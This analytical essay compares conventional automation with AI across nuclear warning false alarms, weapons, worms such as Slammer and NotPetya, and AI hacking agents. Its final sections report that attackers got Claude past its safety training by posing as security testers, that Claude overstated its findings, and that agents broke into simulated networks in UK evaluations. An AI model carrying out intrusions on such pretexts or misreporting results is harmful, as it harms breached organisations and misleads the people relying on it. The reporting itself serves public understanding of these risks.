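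Critics of Gwern accept that people will build agents but think he makes the choice too stark. One, who works in high-frequency trading, said his industry's programs are among the most autonomous in use and also among the most tightly restricted. Choosing your own training examples is very different from acting freely in the world. Another argued that most of a system's intelligence comes from learning to predict fixed data, which doesn't require agency, so the agent can be a thin layer on top. That describes many of today's agents fairly well, but it isn't very comforting because a thin layer is easy to add.

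Karnofsky anticipated the competition argument. He wrote that programmers who released an unsafe agent in a race for power would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop them. He pictured a few reckless people, but companies went on to market agents as products. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that OpenAI's chief executive predicted in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and that Microsoft made agents the focus of its developer conference.

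The same pressure exists without AI. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, a system administrator described how he first writes a program that answers a question and, once it has been reliable for a while, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Despite years of practice, he still gets surprises. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty conventional software. He argues that no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop, so firms struggle to intervene before the losses mount. Removing the human is therefore an old danger, and AI makes it worse by widening the range of jobs people can hand over and steps the program can take.

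### Misuse on the scale of extinction

In one forum debate, a writer argued that people could use AI to kill on a huge scale more easily than AI could do it alone, because a killing machine needs to be good at only one task and doesn't have to escape its creators' control. A commenter replied that misuse threatens extinction only when AI is very powerful, and by then the AI's own conduct matters too. He argued that if it is hard to give AI the right aims, preventing misuse won't save anyone. He saw no point in ranking the two dangers, because humanity wouldn't get a second chance after either. He also described a third route, in which AI systems change one another's values so quickly that they end up indifferent to human welfare, even though nobody misused them and no single system disobeyed.

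If people can already threaten extinction by other means, the commenter's argument doesn't support the view that AI is a special danger. Nuclear weapons seem to be such a means, since people built them without AI and a small number of people could order their use. They don't strictly refute the first half of his reply, because he was talking about misuse of AI.

It is doubtful that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction. A full nuclear war would kill a vast number of people, and the smoke might ruin harvests for years, but to kill everyone, the aftermath would have to reach every group of survivors. A hostile AI that controlled the world could search for survivors, which a bomb cannot do. In the Superintelligence reading group, one commenter thought the important difference between a bomb and an AI was that a bomb can't plan adaptively, while another thought the bomb's limited reach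 mattered more.

A cobalt bomb would spread long-lasting radioactive fallout, but a commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* observed that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had made one. He thought such weapons need enormous infrastructure and political will, whereas an AI agent might one day need only the knowledge of how to build it. Another commenter replied that a bomb able to destroy the planet would benefit nobody, while AI could bring large benefits. This difference may matter more, because companies have strong reasons to build a capable agent, while governments have a reason not to build a weapon that would kill their own people.

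So nuclear weapons don't clearly refute the first half of the argument, but the argument depends heavily on the word "extinction". If the threshold were a few hundred million deaths, it would fail, because people can already kill that many without AI.

The second half also has a gap, because an AI system could be extremely powerful at designing viruses even if its own conduct posed no danger. It would answer questions about biology, and a person would act on the answers.

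### Narrow systems as the first serious danger

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert with a powerful biological model could develop a new bioweapon without general AI, and that damaging cyberattacks don't require it either. Because AI's abilities are uneven, the article expects the first society-wide risks to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. It accepts that losing control of AI would require general AI.

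On this view, a human supplies the intent, as defenders of ordinary automation argue, but the learned system supplies something written rules can't, as their opponents argue. If this is right, the argument over whether general AI has arrived is mostly a distraction.

The history of AI gives this some support. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Richard Ngo observes that AI met several grand challenges, such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected. But *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* points out that GPT-2, an early general language model, beat purpose-built programs at many of their own language tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also ran on general-purpose models. A system that is dangerous in one field may therefore turn out to be fairly capable in many others, in which case the worries about agents apply to it too.

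Ngo has also surveyed the dangers that remain if AI never becomes a general, autonomous agent, though he warned that the survey was very speculative. Much of it concerns political power. The more rulers can rely on AI to keep control, the smaller the group that can hold power, down to a single dictator. He also thought people might train narrow systems to manipulate others, since human psychology changes slowly and many people can supply feedback. He expected quick action against the manipulation of individual politicians, because they are powerful, and slower action against propaganda aimed at everyone else. He considered AI-driven addiction a large public health problem but not a catastrophe.

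Ngo was less worried about centralised services. If a single AI system ran the electricity grid or much of the internet, one bug or virus could cause enormous damage. He thought this problem was fairly predictable and that normal mechanisms would handle it, particularly since people already mistrust AI and doubt its reliability.

A reader who admitted to knowing nothing about finance asked whether this overlooked people who might use narrow AI to manipulate stock markets, and cited the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The objection is reasonable, because a trader may profit from disorder in a market, whereas a grid operator wants the grid to work. But the crash only partly supports it. Regulators responded with new automatic trading halts, the sort of normal mechanism Ngo had in mind, though these came after the damage.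 The market was also fragile enough for conventional automation to break it, since the selling program that regulators identified as the trigger followed a fixed rule about trading volume and ignored the price.

### What each side would expect to see

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu titled their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" (listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*). The complaint has some force, because nobody could collect evidence after the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares predict. But the two sides also disagree about things that people can observe before then.

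- When investigators trace a serious incident back to its cause, defenders of ordinary automation expect to find a person who chose the harm, or a plain malfunction. Their opponents expect more and more cases in which a system worked competently towards something nobody had asked for.
- If AI adds a danger of its own, agents that lose an account or a phone line will increasingly find another route without being told to.
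- If substitution works as Brooks described it for weapons, keeping capable AI away from criminals should hardly change the amount of harm.
- Yudkowsky and Soares expect training on harder tasks to make AI more driven, so that the most capable agents are also the hardest to keep within limits. People who see AI as normal technology would expect better engineering and security to contain the problem.
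- Transformer's position predicts that the first disaster on the scale of a whole society will involve a learned system that is exceptional in one field, probably with a person directing it. A disaster caused by written rules alone would count against it, and so would one in which a general system acted for itself.

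## Weapons and nuclear warning systems

If conventional automation could cause a catastrophe on its own, it would most likely do so through nuclear warning systems. For decades, officers have used programs built on written rules to detect incoming missiles, and an intercontinental missile takes only about 30 minutes to arrive.

In the American warning system of 1980, infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars then tracked the missile. Most of the data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, whose computers were inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some of the radars also reported directly to all four posts.

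*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how officers handled a warning. Duty officers first held a "missile display conference" to look at the data. If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one. In 1979 officers held 1,544 missile display conferences for routine reasons and another 78 for possible threats. From the start of 1979 to the middle of 1980, only four warnings led to a threat assessment conference, and two of those came from faults in NORAD's computers.

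### The training scenario of 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack on the United States. Someone had accidentally let a test scenario into the live warning computers. As designed, the computers automatically forwarded the warning to command centres in the US, Canada and Britain.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, gave President Carter the official explanation. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then fighters and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off,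 but no nuclear-armed bombers had moved.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, concluded that the warning system had worked, because people had caught the mistake. But in a more alarming account from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the screens showed 1,400 ballistic missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The two missile counts could both be right, because Brown's covers only missiles from submarines. NORAD's conclusion after eight minutes is harder to reconcile with an alarm that was over in six, and Brown had an obvious reason to reassure the president.

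*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and software that didn't properly check outgoing warnings. NORAD responded to the 1979 alarm by building a separate $16 million test centre so that nobody would have to test software on the live system again.

### The failed chip of 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines so they could get away if the attack was real. The display went blank, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then the display showed land-based missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and a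 little later the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

According to a fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser circulated two days later (Brzezinski, 1980), the president's airborne command post responded by taxiing into position for takeoff, and its counterpart for the Pacific took off.

Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they decided this because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

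The fault was in a machine that put NORAD's analysis into messages. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A chip failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The messages had none of the standard error checks, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers saw correct data while their equipment sent the other posts warnings of an attack.

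GAO told Congress in 1985 that the faulty chip had cost 46 cents. Engineers had left the equipment as it was to try to reproduce the error. It recurred three days later, and the bomber crews ran to their aircraft again.

### The sunlight of 1983

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) could not find out whether the Soviet warning system had failed in the same way. It had done so in September 1983, but this became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

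Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, had to judge whether the warning was genuine, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not trust the new system. Investigators found that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

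This was a more dangerous kind of error than the American ones. In 1979 and 1980 officers could catch the mistake just by checking the sensors, which were right. The 1983 error came from the sensor, and the radars that could have contradicted it would not have detected a real missile until several minutes into its flight, so Petrov had to guess. However, much of the story rests on his own recollections, and he had no authority to launch anything. If he had called the warning genuine, his superiors and then the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe it.

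A computer can also give a false warning without breaking down. Borning describes how, on 5 October 1960, NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. The equipment worked as specified, but none of its designers had thought about the moon, so proving that the program met its specification would not have prevented the false warning.

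### How close the false alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the 1980 alarms brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war. Borning agreed, although he was much more worried about the system than they were. The auditors, however, said in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

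These judgments are compatible if the danger depends mainly on when the alarm happens. Borning argued that officers in a crisis would be slower to blame a computer for an alarm, and that each side might see the other's precautions as preparations for an attack. In 1980, about 100 bomber crews started their engines after a faulty chip caused a false alarm. The Pentagon said it saw no Soviet response, but officials would not rule out that another false alarm could set off a chain of alerts.

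He also gave an example of how coincidences can look like a plan. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet on the move. A senior American general reportedly feared that this might trigger NATO's plan for a single massive nuclear strike. The supposed jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on an exercise. Better software could not have removed this danger, because people made the mistake when they put the reports together.

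Governments can also make false alarms more dangerous by leaving less time to check them. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. In 1979 William Odom, of the White House national security staff, argued against relying on this policy, writing that warning systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive.

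The physicist Richard Garwin disagreed, at least if American submarines became vulnerable in the future. He proposed launching about 50 missiles if several infrared satellites detected a mass attack. The missiles might stay unarmed until a coded signal armed them in flight. To show that accidents were unlikely, he calculated the chance that random noise would match the launch code. Even if 1,000 random signals arrived every minute, he wrote, the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

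Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading, because it left out everything else that could go wrong. The Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and would not know they were unarmed. Garwin's plan also gave up the check by a second kind of sensor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites and radars each report a false attack on one day in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both report one on the same day with a probability of

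1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

or about once in 2,700 years. With satellites alone, it happens about once in three years. Garwin's use of several satellites would help, since sunlight that fools one may not fool another at a different angle. But satellites that look for the same thing can share the same blind spot, and then the multiplication is wrong.

These alarms were accidents in systems meant to prevent a surprise attack, not the work of someone who programmed a computer to do harm. They show that conventional automation can report a nuclear war that isn't happening, but in each case people still had to decide whether to launch missiles.

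### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to removing people from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Its Perimeter system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. It was supposed to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike had killed the leadership and cut communications. Its rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Once launched, they would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

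The Soviet Perimeter system became widely known in 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair wrote about it. Accounts differ on how much it could do without human approval. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system, said that a small crew in a deep bunker could launch the rockets only if the leadership had switched the system on in a crisis, sensors had then registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the lines to the high command were dead. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) largely follows this account and adds that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. Some other former Soviet officials described a system that could fire without a crew. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders can't check how it works now.

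Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This gave the leader less reason to launch on warning. The argument is good if the crew exists and is free to refuse, but weaker if the system is automatic. Reflected sunlight wouldn't set off sensors that detect blasts and radiation, but a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, caused by terrorists or an accident, might trigger them and cut the lines to the high command at the same time.

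A fully automatic Perimeter would have needed only written rules and 1980s hardware. So conventional automation could probably cause a catastrophe on its own if a government connected it to enough missiles and removed the crew. As far as anyone outside Russia knows, no government has done so.

Adding AI to warning systems might increase the danger. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues that the most critical nuclear systems should exclude AI and use as little software as possible. It argues for excluding AI because engineers can't give strong enough assurances about its behaviour. A machine-learning system would also have no real mass attack to learn from. In 1980, officers recognised the false warning partly because it made no sense. A program that combined all the data into a single plausible picture might hide that kind of clue.

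### Landmines

A landmine follows one rule, which is to explode when something presses on it or pulls its wire. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives the latest count from the Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the campaign to ban these weapons. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* divides the total into 1,955 dead, 4,930 injured and 44 whose fate is unknown.

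The total includes people hurt by unexploded ordnance, such as shells that failed to go off when fired, as well as by mines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* gives a narrower figure of 1,530 casualties from improvised mines that victims set off themselves, more than from any other type of device. About 84% of all the casualties were civilians, and half of the civilians whose age was recorded were children.

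Syria had 1,602 mine casualties, over 50% more than the year before, largely because refugees were returning home after the fall of the Assad government. The fighting that led people to lay many of the mines was over, but a mine explodes when triggered whether or not the fighting has ended.

The harm landmines cause is hard to attribute to ordinary automation, because a landmine has no computer and there is no equivalent worldwide count of harm from weapons with learned guidance to compare it with.

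Armies still want mines, partly because a simple one can cost a few dollars. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland, which has left the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, intends to buy almost 15 million of them, and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. New technology is also making mines easier to produce and deliver, since Ukraine has used 3-D printed mines and mines dropped by drones.

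### Patriot in 2003

Air defence is a better test of rules written into a computer. The American Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them by features such as speed and flight path, and can fire automatically or with an operator's approval.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked communication links that would have given its crew more information about the surrounding airspace. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

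On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Officers ordered the crew to ready the launchers, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired without a further command.

A person approved the first shot and nobody specifically approved the second, but the outcome for the men in the aircraft was much the same. The British inquiry said that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. An operator who has a minute and only one source of information can do little more than agree with the computer. The officers at SAC and the Pentagon had several minutes and a separate line to the sensors, which they used to check the warning.

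A learned classifier might have distinguished a Tornado jet from a missile more reliably than the written rules did, but it might also have made a stranger mistake that was harder to explain. We can't tell from these cases which is safer, but they show that conventional automation can already select and attack the wrong target, even with a human in the loop.

### Cable or AI in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers a direct test of whether conventional and learned systems can substitute for each other, because armies have developed both kinds of solution to the same problem. Both sides use small explosive drones that a pilot steers by live video. Jammers can drown out the radio link, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends towards its target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's drones of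 this type failed to reach their targets, for various reasons.

The conventional solution to jamming is a fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds from a spool as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so a jammer can't block them. In 2025 these drones commonly flew 10 to 20 km, and some had spools of 40 km or more. The cable can snag or break, the spool's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry, and each drone still needs a pilot all the way to the target.

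The learned solution is terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone near the target and selects it on the screen. A program on board then keeps the target in view and steers the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. (Not everything that manufacturers sell as AI guidance is a learned system, since older programs can also follow a patch of an image from frame to frame.)

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Such figures usually come from developers and military units, who have reasons to be optimistic. Only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-enhanced. In 2025 the Pentagon ordered 33,000 AI guidance kits for Ukraine from the company Auterion for about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each. Simpler modules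 cost much less.

The comparison depends on the cost per success. Take $500 as a round price for a radio-controlled drone and $1,000 for one with a cable, and use the middle of Bondar's ranges:

radio control: $500 / 0.15 ≈ $3,300 per hit

AI guidance kit: ($500 + $1,500) / 0.75 ≈ $2,700 per hit

A $1,000 fibre-optic drone would match the AI-guided drone's cost of about $2,700 per hit if it hit its target about 37% of the time. That seems achievable where jamming is the main problem, though reliable hit rates for fibre-optic drones are hard to find. If a $100 module replaced the $1,500 kit, the AI-guided drone would cost only $800 per hit, less than a fibre-optic drone that never missed. These are rough prices from 2025, and both sides in the war change their equipment every few months, so the result could easily have changed since then.

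Conventional guidance is also older than the cable. Borning mentions that the Pershing II, an American nuclear missile of the 1980s, corrected its course by comparing live radar images of the ground with a stored map, and reportedly landed within about 30 metres of its target. The Javelin anti-tank missile can follow a moving vehicle after a soldier has selected it, but each missile costs far more than a small drone. Israel's Harpy, from around 1990, can find its own targets by searching for enemy radar signals, and then dives on the radars.

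All of these depend on something that engineers could describe in advance, such as a landscape, a patch of an image or a radio signal. A learned system can also recognise things that are hard to describe by rule, such as a half-hidden truck seen from an unusual angle, using a cheap camera and a small computer. It could do this hundreds of kilometres beyond the reach of a cable, and one person could launch many drones without steering each of them. In early 2025, however, most of Ukraine's AI drones still relied on a pilot to find and choose the target. Brooks's claim that conventional techniques can replace AI in weapons therefore holds quite well for a single attack within reach of a cable, but much less well for a thousand attacks at once.

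### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

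About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which has a strong military interest in these weapons, was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol.

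The talks define the weapons by function. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention in those steps, and that not all such weapons use AI. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit this definition, although its rules are conventional. A fibre-optic drone does not, because a pilot steers it all the way to the target. A drone with learned guidance is harder to classify. If the pilot chooses the target and the program only follows it, a person has selected the target, but a software update that let the drone look for another one would change that.

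This is close to what Brooks wanted, but AI still matters because of its effect on predictability. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, as well as those that target people directly. The UN has warned that AI may make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain. A functional rule could therefore restrict many weapons that use machine learning without mentioning the technology.

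### Order and cost

Weapons strongly support the claim that ordinary automation makes computers dangerous before general AI exists. Mines, homing missiles, automatic air defences and nuclear warning computers killed people or raised false alarms decades before armies put guidance systems trained by machine learning on cheap drones.

The claim about cost is true for some purposes. A mine is probably cheaper than any learned system for making a field dangerous to walk through, and a missile only needs to track its own position to hit a building. Within about 20 km, a cable may be a cheaper way to avoid jamming than an expensive AI kit. Learned guidance has the advantage when targets move or hide, when they are far away, or when an army wants to attack more of them than it has pilots for. That advantage will probably grow as the modules get cheaper, while a drone guided by cable will always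 need a pilot.

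## Malware and AI hacking agents

For most of its history, malware has been conventional automation. Worms spread fastest because they don't need anyone to open a file or click on a link. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected most of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes. It was 376 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph.

### How Slammer spread and why it stalled

The Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. An infected machine picked internet addresses at random and sent each one a copy of the worm in a single packet of data. Any machine with the flaw that received the packet became infected and started sending copies too.

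Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that each infected machine at first tried about 4,000 addresses per second. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines. An infected machine therefore found new victims at a rate of roughly

4,000 × 75,000 / 4,300,000,000 ≈ 0.07 per second

or one every 14 seconds. Since each victim immediately joined in, this rate would double the number of infected machines about every 10 seconds. The doubling time that the researchers measured was 8.5 seconds, give or take one. Part of the gap may be because 75,000 is a lower bound. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses and could not observe them all.

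At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. The spread took longer because a worm runs out of victims:

new infections per second = r × I × (1 − I/N)

Here r is the early rate of 0.07, I is the number of machines already infected, and N is the number that can be infected. While I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half of the worm's successful hits land on machines that already have it. Slammer's copies also slowed each other down by competing for bandwidth. After about three minutes, the infected machines were sending 55 million packets per second.

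Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, adds that the worm disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many network operators blocked the worm's packets within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every computer it could. Slammer is a clear example of Wiener's point about speed, since the 376-byte program had no intelligence.

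The worm's author didn't need to be brilliant either. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in its random number generator that limited each copy to part of the internet. The worm spread anyway because different copies started from different numbers. It also depended on the many administrators who hadn't installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw, released about six months earlier.

### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike cost

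NotPetya, released in June 2017, was much more destructive. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military, which had hidden the malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread through company networks, scrambled the contents of disks, and displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their data back.

The NotPetya malware almost certainly cost several billion dollars, but the usual figure of $10 billion is an informed guess. It comes from a White House estimate that the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018, and the government didn't publish a breakdown. The six company losses that Greenberg listed, including $870 million at the drugmaker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, add up to about $2.3 billion. Those figures are uncertain too, since Merck later claimed $1.4 billion in a dispute with its insurers.

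On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed far more computers than Slammer had infected by sending its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million Windows machines. The new file made CrowdStrike's program look for 21 pieces of data when it had only 20, so the program read a part of memory it shouldn't have. Because the program ran deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. A checking program should have caught the bad file but missed it because of a separate bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed someone to repair them by hand.

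Parametrix, which models losses for insurers, estimated that the crash cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. The estimate comes from a model rather than a sum of invoices. It omits smaller firms and most organisations outside the United States, so the worldwide cost was probably higher. Microsoft's count of affected machines is better evidence than any of the dollar figures. Nobody at CrowdStrike intended harm, and the crash was the kind of failure that Parnas warned about.

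All three programs could do only what their authors, deliberately or not, had put into them. Slammer had one way into a computer, so a patched machine was immune. NotPetya used a leaked American hacking tool, for which Microsoft had already issued a patch, but it also collected passwords from infected machines, which let it enter patched ones. If neither method worked on a computer, NotPetya could not invent another. A fixed program uses the weaknesses its author knew about and stops spreading once people patch them, unless the author releases a new version.

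### Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

An AI agent might get around this limit by looking for weaknesses itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first widely reported case of agents doing most of the work in a real hacking campaign. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002.

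According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the hackers used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers got past Claude's safety training by telling it they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. Anthropic said the intrusions succeeded in a small number of cases.

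Other security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let defenders look for the same intruders on their own networks, so outsiders could not check its account. Some doubted that hackers could get so much more out of Claude than honest users did. LeCun accused the company of frightening people to get regulation it wanted. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

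Anthropic has an interest in making its model look powerful, although admitting that the model had helped spies was unflattering. The figure of 80 to 90% measures how much of the work Claude did, not how important that work was, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic also reported that Claude's output often overstated what it had found, for example by listing passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. The agents relied mostly on existing open-source hacking tools, so conventional programs still did much of the technical work, while Claude took over choosing which one to run next.

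### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

It is now hard to doubt that AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and tells AI agents to break into them. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

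AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave further results in May, including some for Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, is about a more secure network whose designers had not planted any route for the attacker to find.

| Model | Simulated network | Result |
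|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, May version | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
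| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI first credited GPT-5.5 with 2 successes out of 10, and the change to 3 means very little. Twelve successes out of 12 is firmer evidence, since a model that succeeded 75% of the time would do that in only about one in 30 sets of 12 attempts.

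AISI's test networks also lacked defences that a careful company would have. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists more limitations. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one of Windows' protections, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

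Even so, Zero Energy directly tests the limit that Slammer and NotPetya shared, because nobody had to know the weakness beforehand. The agents received only a goal. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had spent five months building the network, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

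Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was more cautious, saying that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

He also advised organisations to install patches within hours instead of days. Faster patching would have stopped Slammer, and it gives an AI agent less time to exploit a flaw after it becomes public. But it slightly increases the other danger from ordinary automation, which is that an update can itself cause harm, as it did for NotPetya's first victims and CrowdStrike's customers.

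### What an attack costs

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. The newer model's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

AISI has not said how long a human expert would need for Zero Energy, so an exact comparison isn't possible. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, an expert would have to finish in about 1 hour and 40 minutes to match $168. That seems very unlikely on a network that took five months to build and secure.

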